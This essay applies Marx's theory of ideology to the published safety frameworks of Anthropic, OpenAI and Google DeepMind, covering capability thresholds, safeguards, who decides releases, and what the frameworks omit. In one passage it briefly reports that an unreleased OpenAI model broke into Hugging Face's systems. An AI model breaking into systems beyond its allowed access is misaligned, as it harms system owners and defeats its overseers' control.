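# Marx's theory of ideology and AI developers' published safety commitments

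## What AI developers publish about safety, and the question asked of it

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which severe risks it tests for, what protections it will add when a model proves dangerous, and who decides whether to release a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such a document, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

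Karl Marx's theory of ideology is a nineteenth-century account of how widely shared beliefs can help sustain an unequal economic order. It is relevant to AI developers' safety frameworks because the companies that write them also earn money from the models, and a promise of safety may make people more willing to accept their products.

### Developers, models and deployment

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time. During training, which is expensive, the company adjusts the model's weights, the huge set of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model can write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so developers usually guard the weights closely.

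Deployment means making a model available for use, usually by selling it. Members of the public subscribe to a chat application, and businesses pay to build the model into their own products. Google released its latest model to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers on the same day in October, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), external deployment means release to anyone outside Google, and internal deployment means use by Google's own employees. Internal deployment brings in no revenue directly, but a model that writes code or runs experiments for its developer can do damage before it reaches any customer.

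Caution about external deployment costs developers money. If they delay a model's release until it has better safeguards, they earn nothing from customers for it during the delay, and a competitor may release a similar one first.

### What a framework contains

The frameworks cover a short list of dangers. All those compared below include help with making biological or chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research so much that people can no longer supervise it. For each danger, the developer sets one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a model meets the lowest weapons threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if it could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The threshold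 depends on how the model could be misused, so a model can cross it before anyone has been harmed.

Tests show whether a model is near a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first run automated tests and can then order slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined criminal would look for ways round the refusals. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound of what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

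A safeguard is a measure that makes a dangerous ability less likely to lead to harm. Some safeguards change the model itself, for example by training it to refuse certain requests. Others are placed around the model: filters that screen questions and answers, identity checks on customers, monitoring of the model's actions, limits on its internet access, and security against theft of the model's weights.

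The remaining parts are about power inside the company. Each framework has a procedure for deciding whether the safeguards are good enough, and each company keeps the right to rewrite its rules. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Even a small amendment can change what counts as compliance. Anthropic (2026) reports in its version history that it once finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid hurried testing.

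### One rule, from test result to release

OpenAI's rule on cyberattacks, which the company has recently had to apply, shows how the parts fit together. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if, given suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them "without human intervention". It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

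Staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper testing. If the model has crossed it, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate. It sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, who decides.

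The standard throughout requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It puts no number on "sufficiently", so the rule specifies who must judge the safeguards and on what evidence, but not how much risk may remain.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra. Around the same time, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By 18 August, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run of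 that kind on hold, and imposed stricter isolation and monitoring on work with Astra. Some of that work continued under the new controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

The company released the model twenty-seven days after the first warning. The threshold set a condition on deployment rather than banning it. The dates are consistent with the framework having slowed the company down, and also with it having provided the steps by which a model with unprecedented attack capabilities became an acceptable product.

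The episode also exposed a gap in the framework. Version 2, from April 2025, gives example safeguards only for the High level. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting it when Astra did, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI appears not to have published a successor by early December.

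### The texts now in force, and who can overrule safety advice

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and loss of control |
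| Standard for going ahead | A reasoned case that benefits justify the risks | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Remaining risk is "acceptable" |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Who stands above them | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, with a required vote in one case | Board, which may reverse a decision | Not specified |

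OpenAI is the most explicit about how little power its safety advisers have. Leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, may reject their recommendations, and may decide without them. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it cannot block a decision by withholding its view. The board of directors can overturn leadership's decisions, which makes it the only check in the document that can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes.

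Anthropic comes closer to giving safety staff a veto. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee responsible for carrying out the policy, approves deployment decisions together with the chief executive. The policy has no rule for disagreements between them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only when the case for deployment rests largely on the claim that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

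Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, must have outsiders review it. The reviewers can criticise the company publicly but cannot stop a release. GovAI welcomed the added transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

Google's text is the vaguest. It allows a release once the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, but Google does not identify that function. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI staff member, praises the new version of the framework for catching some risks earlier but objects that it does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the framework whether anyone at Google has overruled safety advice, or even who could have.

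The companies' commitments also differ. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone. OpenAI and Google also let other developers' conduct affect how much protection they require. These are the companies' own policies, but the law has begun to require something similar, and OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers duties under European law, among others. Companies can also be more cautious than their frameworks require. Anthropic reserves the freedom to pause in situations its policy does not cover, and on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

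### What the frameworks leave out

None of the three companies sets a threshold or safeguard for wages, job losses, ownership of the models and the income from them, or the conditions of data workers, who label examples and rate answers to train the models.

The texts mention human labour mainly as a measure of AI capability. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Google has a similar test for any of its teams working on AI capabilities. The danger in both cases is how fast AI might then improve, or what others could do with such a model. Neither company's assessment covers what would happen to the researchers. Employees also appear as possible thieves or saboteurs, and as people who might report a breach of the rules. Anthropic makes narrow commitments to workers, promising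 to protect those who report a breach and not to use contracts to stop staff raising safety concerns in public.

The companies give reasons for the short list. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Mass unemployment could easily cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it seems to fail the last condition because it would probably arrive gradually and governments could do something about it. In 2025 OpenAI removed political persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the criteria, and now handles it through other policies. Google kept a threshold for harmful manipulation, so what counts as a "severe risk" is partly each company's choice.

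Anthropic and Google both point to other policies and research for the harms their frameworks omit. A document can be narrow without being dishonest, just as a fire code doesn't cover the wages of the people in the building. The narrow scope would matter if readers took a finding that a model is safe enough to release, which concerns only a handful of catastrophes, to mean that its release is fair to everyone it affects.

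### Restraint, reassurance, or both

A framework restrains a company if, without it, the company would have released a model sooner or with weaker safeguards. It reassures an audience if the audience accepts the release because the framework exists. That audience may include customers, regulators and the company's own staff, who have to be willing to build the model.

The companies say that publishing safety commitments both reassures outsiders and pushes safety work forward. OpenAI has a chapter entitled "Building trust", and wants the public, governments and other companies to be able to rely on it to keep its commitments. Anthropic hopes that publishing safety goals will force through work that can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The two aims are compatible, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company holds both, because one that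 wanted only to reassure people would have good reason to write much the same sentences.

Marx's theory is one proposed way to find out which effect a document has. It concerns what a belief does once many people hold it, rather than whether the authors are sincere: whose position the belief protects, what it hides, and whether it would survive if people understood why they held it. Applying the theory to a safety framework means asking whether the belief that developers have the dangers under control helps to make the present way of building and selling AI look justified, and whether that belief is false or misleading. Both questions are necessary because evidence that a framework reassures people doesn't show that it deceives them. If the framework really does hold a company back, people who feel safer because of it are not mistaken on that point.

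## How Marx thought beliefs hide and justify alienation

Marx's account begins with the harm that beliefs hide or excuse, which he called alienation. He described it most fully in notebooks he wrote in Paris in 1844 and never published. In other works, from an essay on religion to his late economics, he tried to explain why the people who suffer from alienation usually put up with it.

### The four separations

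Alienation is a harmful separation between things that belong together. In *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, Marx described four such separations in the life of a wage worker: from the product, from the activity of working, from human nature and from other people.

The employer owns what the worker makes. Marx also objects that this product becomes capital, which gives the employer power over the worker. The harder people work, the more they add to that power. The philosopher Kandiyali (2019), in *Historical Materialism*, warns against reading this too literally, since workers do not take orders from the objects they make. Workers face an economic system that looks to them like an outside force, although their own work keeps it going.

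While workers are working, their activity also belongs to the employer. They do it only to earn a living. Marx's evidence is that people avoid such work as soon as nothing forces them to do it, and feel at home only when they are not working.

Marx explained the separation from human nature by comparing people with animals. Bees and beavers build only what they or their young immediately need. Human beings can plan what they make, choose the standard they make it to, and care whether it is beautiful. Marx thought this free and conscious production was the distinctive human ability, and that someone who works only to stay alive reduces it to a means of survival. This also separates people from one another, because those who treat their own work as a means come to treat other people that way. Kandiyali's examples are workers who compete for the same jobs, and workers and consumers who see each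 other only as a way of getting what they want.

The other three separations count as harms only if Marx is right about human nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Marx* (2003), someone who thinks people are naturally solitary and selfish could agree that capitalism isolates them and makes them selfish, but deny that this is alienation. A reader who rejects Marx's disputed view of a good human life therefore has no reason to think there is any alienation for beliefs to hide.

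For Marx, work could be secure, well paid and short in hours and still be alienated. He dismissed a forced rise in wages as "better payment for the slave". He welcomed industrial technology and blamed alienation on the social arrangements under which people used it.

### Being alienated and feeling it

People can be alienated without knowing it. Kandiyali calls alienation objective when something about society prevents people from living an unalienated life, whatever they think of their situation, and subjective when they don't feel at home in their society. Marx expected the two to occur together, with objective alienation causing the subjective kind, but either can occur without the other. Someone with no chance of fulfilling work may still be content because religion offers comfort or ideology obscures their situation. It is also possible to feel estranged from a society that provides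 what one needs.

Marx thought that even the people who gain from capitalism were alienated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of *The Holy Family* (1845), he wrote that capitalists, like workers, miss out on the right kind of activity, but feel at ease in their estrangement and strengthened by it.

In Marx's view, people can be alienated without feeling it, and his theory of ideology tries to explain why. This also makes the theory harder to check, because a survey that finds most workers satisfied does not refute it. A critic who says those workers are mistaken needs some other basis for the claim, which for Marx was his view of human nature.

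Marx wrote in his 1844 notebooks that political economy, the economics of his time, "conceals the estrangement inherent in the nature of labor". Economists analysed wages, rent and profit, and started from private property without explaining it. They did not examine the relation between workers and their products. Even if all their wage figures were correct, a reader would have learned nothing about alienation from them.

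### Religion as comfort and justification

Marx used religion as his model for a belief that grows out of suffering. The philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach had argued in 1841 that people invented God by projecting their own best qualities onto an imaginary being, and then felt weak and sinful by comparison. Feuerbach treated this as an intellectual mistake that education could correct.

In his 1844 essay *A Contribution to the Critique of Hegel's Philosophy of Right*, Marx agreed that people make religion and argued that they do so because they live in a society where they cannot develop their abilities or belong to a real community of equals. They do both in imagination instead. He called religion the "universal basis of consolation and justification" for such a society, since it comforts people who suffer and lends moral approval to the order that makes them suffer.

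The essay contains Marx's best-known phrase, that religion is "the opium of the people". The comparison is less contemptuous than it sounds, because opium was a painkiller. In the same passage Marx called religion a protest against real suffering, so in his view believers have correctly noticed that something is wrong. Kandiyali adds that, for Marx, religion was created by believers themselves, not invented by a ruling class to keep them quiet.

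Good evidence is normally enough to correct an ordinary error, but argument alone will not remove a belief that meets a need. Marx wrote that to ask people to give up their illusions about their condition is to ask them "to give up a condition that requires illusions". Kandiyali compares criticism of religion to taking away a patient's painkiller, and concludes that Marx advised against such criticism. This seems too strong, because in the same essay Marx credits criticism with plucking "the imaginary flowers on the chain" so that people will throw off the chain itself. On a more modest reading, criticism can prepare people to change their conditions, but the illusion will keep its appeal until they do.

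### Ruling ideas and the common interest

The need for comfort explains why unhappy people want consoling beliefs, but not why a whole society would come to share beliefs that suit its richest members. Marx and Friedrich Engels, his collaborator for forty years, took up that question in *The German Ideology*, manuscripts from 1845–46 that also stayed unpublished in Marx's lifetime.

Marx and Engels claim that "the ideas of the ruling class are in every epoch the ruling ideas". Their reason is that the class that owns the means of material production, such as land and factories, also controls what they call the means of mental production. In their day that would have meant mainly printing presses and newspapers. People without such means mostly encounter ideas that others have produced and distributed.

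Marx and Engels thought the ruling class had its own division of labour and did not act as a single conspirator. Some members run things, while its thinkers, or "ideologists", make a living by perfecting the class's illusions about itself. The ideologists may come to oppose the active members, even with some hostility, but Marx and Engels predicted that the quarrel would end as soon as something endangered the class as a whole. An ideologist can be sincere and independent-minded in normal times, but that independence is tested when it would make the class lose its position.

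In the manuscripts, Marx and Engels also argue that any class that wants to rule has to present its own interest as everyone's interest, and its ideas as the only rational ones. They give the example of a country where king, aristocracy and bourgeoisie (the owners of capital) are competing for power and none can win. The separation of powers then becomes the dominant doctrine, and people call it an "eternal law", although it reflects a temporary balance between the three groups.

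A class's claim to represent the common interest may be true at first. A class that is overthrowing an old order does share many interests with the other groups under that order. When the French bourgeoisie overthrew the aristocracy, many workers gained the chance to rise, though only by becoming bourgeois themselves. Marx wrote in a marginal note about the illusion of common interests that "in the beginning this illusion is true". The claim becomes misleading later, when the new rulers keep making it after their interests have diverged from everybody else's. So a claim about the common interest has to be checked again as circumstances change, even if it was true when first made.

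After describing the religious and philosophical notions of German intellectuals, Marx and Engels say that for the mass of workers such notions do not exist, or dissolved long ago. This fits badly with their claim that the ideas of people without the means of mental production are "subject to" the ruling class. They may have meant only that workers ignored German philosophy, but the manuscripts leave it unclear whether ruling ideas mainly deceive the workers or the rulers.

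In the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), Marx states the general principle behind this: people's social existence determines their consciousness, not the other way round. He argues that just as nobody should judge an individual by "what he thinks about himself", historians should not judge a period of upheaval by how people at the time understood it. They should explain that understanding by the economic conflicts of the period.

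In the preface, Marx also uses "ideological" more broadly, for the legal, political, religious, artistic and philosophical forms in which people "become conscious of this conflict and fight it out". In this sense the rebels have an ideology too, and it helps them see the conflict. Elsewhere Marx treated ideology as an obstacle to seeing such conflict. The philosopher McCarney (1980), in *The Real World of Ideology*, cites Marx's history of the Paris workers' rising of June 1848, which describes the official leaders of French democracy as so steeped in republican ideology that they took weeks to understand that two classes had just fought a battle.

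### A wage that seems to pay for the whole day

Marx's best worked example of a misleading belief is an ordinary one about wages. It appears in *Capital Volume One* (1867) and depends on a distinction between labour and labour-power. Labour-power is the ability to work, which a worker sells for the day. Labour is the use the employer makes of that ability. Similarly, a firm that hires a machine pays for the machine's time, and this payment is separate from the value of what the machine produces.

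Marx held that the value of any commodity depends on the labour necessary to produce it. The value of labour-power therefore depends on the labour needed to produce the food, clothing and other goods that keep the worker alive and able to work. He supposes that a day's supply of these goods takes 6 hours of labour to produce, and that 6 hours of labour has a money value of 3 shillings. The worker's daily wage is therefore 3 shillings, which is the full value of the labour-power the worker sold.

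But the working day lasts 12 hours. The worker creates 6 shillings of value in that day, because the value created depends on how long the worker works, not on the wage. The employer pays 3 shillings in wages and keeps the other 3. The worker therefore spends 6 hours replacing the value of the wage, which Marx called necessary labour, and 6 hours working unpaid, which he called surplus labour. He called the owners' taking of this surplus labour exploitation.

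Nobody can see this division on payday, when, as Marx put it, "all labour appears as paid labour". The worker receives 3 shillings after working 12 hours, so the 3 shillings looks like the price of 12 hours' work. That comes to threepence for every hour, so none of the hours looks unpaid.

Marx contrasted wage labour with two older systems. Under the corvée, a feudal duty, peasants worked for themselves and for their lord at different times and in different places, so they could see exactly how much work they did for the lord. Slavery misleads in the opposite direction from wages. All of a slave's work looks unpaid because the owner has a claim to everything, even though part of it replaces the cost of the slave's own food and shelter. Marx mocked a London newspaper for protesting that slaves in the American South worked "absolutely for nothing", and suggested that it compare the daily cost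 of a slave with that of a free worker in the East End of London.

The wage looks like payment for labour, so it misleads people without anyone having to lie. Workers exchange something for money, as in any other sale, and they receive the money after the work, as if for the work. They earn more for longer hours, and a skilled worker earns more than a clumsy one. If the wage rises from 3 to 4 shillings while the day stays at 12 hours, workers naturally conclude that the price of 12 hours' labour has gone up. Employers have the same impression. They try to buy everything cheaply and sell it at a high price, and they think their profit comes from doing so.

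Much of what people believe about the wage is accurate. The worker agreed to it and received it, and in Marx's example it equals the full value of what he sold. People go wrong when they take this fair exchange for the whole relation between worker and employer, because it leaves out what happens during the working day. Someone could check every statement in the employment contract, find nothing false, and still miss this error. Likewise, checking a company's published safety promises sentence by sentence would not reveal what readers wrongly conclude from them together.

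Marx's figures depend on the theory that labour determines value, which many critics reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that he gave no good reason to single out labour as the source of profit. A theorist could use the same mathematics to show that corn creates more value than it costs. The economist John Roemer avoided this problem by defining exploitation through a direct comparison of hours. Someone who works 8 hours for a wage that buys at most a coat, which took 4 hours to make, has given 8 hours of work for 4. Price tags and payslips don't show this inequality either, so the main point of the wage example doesn't depend on the labour theory of value. The inequality isn't necessarily unjust, however. People who pay taxes to support others who cannot work also give more labour than they get back, and few would call that exploitation.

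### Hiding a flaw and making it seem right

Beliefs can protect an unequal order by masking its flaws, so that people don't notice them, or by justifying its flaws, so that people notice but accept them. A peasant under the corvée knew how many days he worked for the lord. A belief could not easily have masked that, but the belief that God had placed lords above peasants could have justified it. The wage masks unpaid hours, so workers don't object to them and nobody needs to justify them.

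Masking can also help justify what it hides. Marx called the way the wage appears the basis of "all the juridical notions of both labourer and capitalist", meaning their shared ideas of what is lawful and fair. If every hour of work appears to be paid, a labour contract looks like an exchange between free and equal parties, and the profit looks like the employer's by right.

Workers who believe that wages are payment for their labour do not necessarily become passive. Markus (1983), in *Concepts of Ideology in Marx*, points out that they can still demand fair wages. But they cannot easily imagine a society that organises work without wages. The belief lets them dispute the terms of wage labour while hiding the arrangement itself. Evidence that people complain, bargain and win concessions therefore does not rule out that they hold an ideological belief.

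The political economists gave Marx his main example of justification. According to McCarney, Marx returned repeatedly to their assumption that capitalist relations are natural and follow eternal laws. If that were true, nobody would be to blame for the results, and any attempt to abolish the relations would fail. Appeals to unity can have a similar effect. When the French newspaper *La Réforme* lamented in 1848 that class conflict had destroyed patriotic feeling, Marx replied that this feeling had allowed both classes to hide their separate interests.

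Once someone reveals a flaw, a belief that masked it loses its effect, but a belief that justifies the flaw can still persuade people who know about it. A company that openly describes a danger in its safety framework is not masking that danger, but it may still be persuading readers that it is right to take the risk.

### The marks of an ideological belief

Marx never defined ideology, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a definition from these texts. Ideology in his critical sense consists of widely held ideas that are false or misleading, and that persist because they help keep a class-divided society stable. Marx thought this stability needed explaining because the majority seemed to have good reason to rebel and usually did not. He explained it partly by ideology, along with force and the daily need to earn a living. A belief is typically ideological if it has three features,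 which concern its content, origin and function.

An ideological belief is false or misleading. It typically presents the owners' interest as everyone's interest, or a historical arrangement as a natural one. An honest scientific error can be false without being ideological. The encyclopedia mentions a harder case, from the philosopher Raymond Geuss, in which a person holds a belief only because it is consoling. Arguably the person holds it ideologically even if it is true, because its truth is not why they believe it.

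Marx thought ideology comes from the way society appears to the people in it. Workers and employers form their idea of the wage mainly from contracts, working hours and pay packets, rather than from propaganda, and these things really do look the way workers and employers describe them.

In Marx's theory, an ideological belief is widespread because it stabilises the economic order. This is a functional explanation, which explains why something exists or persists by the effect it has. It is a stronger claim than saying that the belief is useful to owners. Umbrella sellers profit when people believe it will rain, but people believe it because of the forecast. For Marx's claim to hold, an idea must have caught on because it hides or justifies a flaw in society, not because the evidence supports it.

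It is hard to show that an idea spread for that reason, and the political theorist Jon Elster objected that Marx never properly explained why one would. Marx's texts do suggest two mechanisms. First, owners control the means of mental production, which affects the ideas people encounter. Second, people need consolation, which affects the ideas they are ready to accept. The encyclopedia describes this as a need for stories that justify one's social position, so it can influence the comfortable as well as the poor. If both mechanisms are at work, owners promote ideas that suit them, and other people have their own reasons to welcome those ideas.

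Scholars disagree about how much ownership of the press matters. Markus argues that, for Marx, people accept the dominant ideas mainly because of everyday economic life, and less because of any monopoly over publishing. On this account, however, everyday thinking is confused, and the appearances that support it begin to break down in an economic crisis. Churches, schools and legal institutions then matter more, because they organize these loose ideas into a coherent system and explain away experiences that contradict them.

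### What Marx left unsettled

The three marks are a reconstruction, because Marx left only scattered remarks on ideology over some thirty years, not a sustained theory. McCarney describes the reader's task as finding a pattern in a set of clues. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, commentators have found two, three and even five models in the texts. Sometimes "ideology" describes a group's beliefs and rituals without criticising them, and sometimes it means a worldview that gives a group its sense of identity. The critical sense is the most important to Marx's social theory, and calling a safety framework ideological could be an accusation only in that sense.

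Markus finds that Marx most often used the word "ideology" to attack intellectuals who believed that ideas drive history, and never applied it to everyday thinking. If that is right, Marx did not himself call the belief about wages ideology, even though it is the clearest example of what later writers mean by the term. The reconstruction connects his analysis of wages to his remarks on ruling ideas, a connection made partly by his interpreters.

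McCarney disputes that ideology must be false or misleading. He reads Marx as counting ideas as ideological if and only if they serve the interests of some class in its struggle with others. They must do so through their content, by favouring one side's position, and not through their incidental effects. If *Capital* had helped capitalists by alerting them to the need for reforms, it would still not have been capitalist ideology.

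An entirely accurate document could still be ideological on McCarney's reading. Under the encyclopedia's, accuracy is a defence against the charge of being ideological, provided that the document does not mislead as a whole. The encyclopedia's reading is more useful as a test because it gives the document's writers a way to show that the charge is wrong.

The phrase most people now associate with the theory, "false consciousness", comes from Engels rather than Marx. He used it in *Engels to Franz Mehring*, a letter from July 1893, ten years after Marx's death. Engels wrote that a thinker produces ideology consciously, but does not know the real motives behind it and imagines others. Ideology therefore differs from lying, since someone who knew the real motives would not be engaged in ideology.

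Marx thought some defenders of capitalism were insincere. McCarney quotes a later afterword to *Capital*, in which Marx says that "hired prizefighters" replaced disinterested economists once the class struggle had intensified. The prizefighters asked whether a theorem was useful to capital instead of whether it was true.

In the same letter Engels admitted that he and Marx had concentrated on tracing political and legal ideas back to economic facts, and had neglected "the ways and means by which these notions, etc., come about". He said he had always noticed this mistake only afterwards.

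## The case that safety commitments are ideology

The case that safety frameworks are ideology is that they, along with the companies' other statements about safety, lead people to accept a commercial business as a service to humanity. This argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. Someone who makes it can agree that the dangers are real, that the companies' safety staff are sincere, and that most sentences in the frameworks are accurate. The argument starts from how much money depends on people seeing the business this way, then turns to the beliefs that are supposed to persuade them: that the companies want what everyone wants, that stronger AI is coming anyway, and that safety is a technical job for whoever builds the model.

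### The money at stake

Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company still made an operating loss. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also committed to $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, and expected to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing power. At the third-quarter rate, the commitments alone equal about thirteen years of revenue. Unless the payments are spread over a very long period, Anthropic can meet them only by selling far more AI or raising more money. A long halt to deployment would cut its income while many of the bills continued.

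Marx attributed this kind of pressure to competition, not to the greed of individual owners. Steinhoff (2023) applies this to AI in *AI ethics as subordinated innovation network*, arguing that a company that spends money on anything other than increasing its value loses ground to its rivals and eventually disappears, whatever its chief executive believes. Steinhoff notes that the free-market economist Milton Friedman reached a similar conclusion, that the only social responsibility of a business is to increase its profits. If they are right, a company will keep a costly safety commitment only while it helps the business. This seems too strict. Competition limits what a company can afford, but a company whose revenue has grown more than tenfold in a year can afford some spending that doesn't help the business.

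The figures show a motive for wanting the public's trust, but not that the trust is misplaced. A company with the same costs and excellent safeguards would also want people to know about the safeguards.

### A company's interest as everyone's interest

Marx and Engels thought that any class that wants to rule has to present its own interest as the common interest. OpenAI has written that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (quoted in *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou's 2026 study of how AI companies write about safety). A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests first, and company directors usually owe it to the company and its shareholders. In the same document, OpenAI says it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address AI's effects on society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI thus presents humanity's interest as a reason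 for it to build the most capable models, which its business also requires.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) finds the same pattern in two essays that AI chief executives published in autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by OpenAI's Sam Altman and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors, and both use "we" sometimes for humanity and sometimes for the company. Amodei hardly mentions Anthropic because, he explains, he does not want to sound like a propagandist. Barkett thinks this makes the essay more effective. Amodei describes a future in which AI has cured most diseases, so anyone who wants to slow AI down seems to be asking the sick to wait, and critics have to justify themselves instead of the companies.

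The frameworks appeal to a narrower common interest that is harder to dispute, since almost everybody wants to prevent an attack with a biological weapon. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, describes an "illusion of neutrality" that comes from concentrating on outcomes nobody favours. This lets people avoid questions they disagree on, such as how to weigh present harms against distant ones. The paper is criticising longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, but the point also applies to a framework that covers only catastrophes. The public does share the company's interest in preventing a catastrophe, but it does not follow that the public shares its interest in releasing the model.

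Loi and colleagues also argue that longtermists focus on risks that "don't threaten current business models or investor returns". In their view, either AI remains controllable and profits are safe, or it becomes uncontrollable and profits no longer matter. This doesn't fit the frameworks well, because their thresholds apply long before human extinction. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks as Astra approached a threshold. It would be more accurate to say that a framework can delay a product but never addresses who should own it or receive its income.

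### Stronger AI as something bound to come

Marx criticised economists for treating capitalism as the result of natural laws. Barkett makes a similar complaint about Altman, who lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age and then presents the "Intelligence Age" as next. This makes AI look like a stage of history rather than the result of decisions by particular companies and investors. The evidence on Amodei is weaker. Barkett quotes his remark that "this is where humanity was already headed", but Amodei was writing about democracy and the rule of law, which he expected AI to bring sooner. He also called the movement toward them a "statistical tendency" and said it might not be inevitable.

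If people assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities in all areas) is coming, they treat it as a fixed constraint on policy. They then debate how to make it safe and stop asking whether anyone should build it, or who should. Loi and colleagues object that people should treat it as one possible outcome, which governments could promote or prevent.

A framework can have this effect without containing any prophecy, because it sets out what the developer must do to continue. Even OpenAI's rule to halt development at the Critical level applies only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. None of the three frameworks gives the public a say in whether the company should build the next model. The competitor clauses, which let a developer change its safety requirements in response to what rivals do, are also based on the expectation that rivals will go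 ahead.

That expectation may be correct. If several other companies continue, one company's halt may achieve little. But each company is also one of the rivals that the others cite. When they all give this reason, the result of their own decisions looks like an outside force. As in Marx's account of the wage, accurate statements add up to a misleading picture. Anthropic's pause, announced on 30 November, counts against this part of the case because it shows that a leading developer can still treat going ahead as a choice.

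### Safety as a technical job for the builder

The frameworks have no thresholds for wages, job losses or ownership. Critics think the word "safety" makes this omission hard to notice. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, illustrates the danger with a case from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs by declaring a right to safety from "lawless violence". According to Murakawa, this made lawful violence by the state seem legitimate. Reformers then concentrated on modernising the police and making procedures fair, and the prison system grew. Chen fears that critics of AI will similarly end up with audits and reporting requirements as their only tools, and be unable to challenge the use of people's data and labour that makes AI profitable.

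Chen was writing about government policy, but *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Black racism and AI safety, makes a related objection to the frameworks. Their rules require a company to act if a model reaches a threshold. Harms that no rule mentions are "architecturally absent", because evidence of them cannot trigger any action. This is a more serious charge than overlooking a problem. Even proof that a model had put a million people out of work would not, by itself, take the model across any threshold in the three frameworks.

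In Marx's account, a day's wage appears to pay for the whole day's work, although some of the hours are unpaid. A finding that a model is safe enough to release can also look complete when it is not. Both leave out who does the work and who keeps the proceeds. But a payslip doesn't show the unpaid hours, whereas a safety framework lists the dangers it covers, so any reader can notice what is missing. The ideology reading therefore needs evidence that readers fail to notice these omissions.

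Academics were also leaving labour out before any company published a framework, so the frameworks can't be the original cause of the habit. *Ideal theory in AI ethics* (2020) complained that AI ethics scholars had written a great deal about police use of technology and much less about the working conditions behind the industry's profits. Marx would have expected this blind spot to extend well beyond the companies.

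### How three companies write about safety

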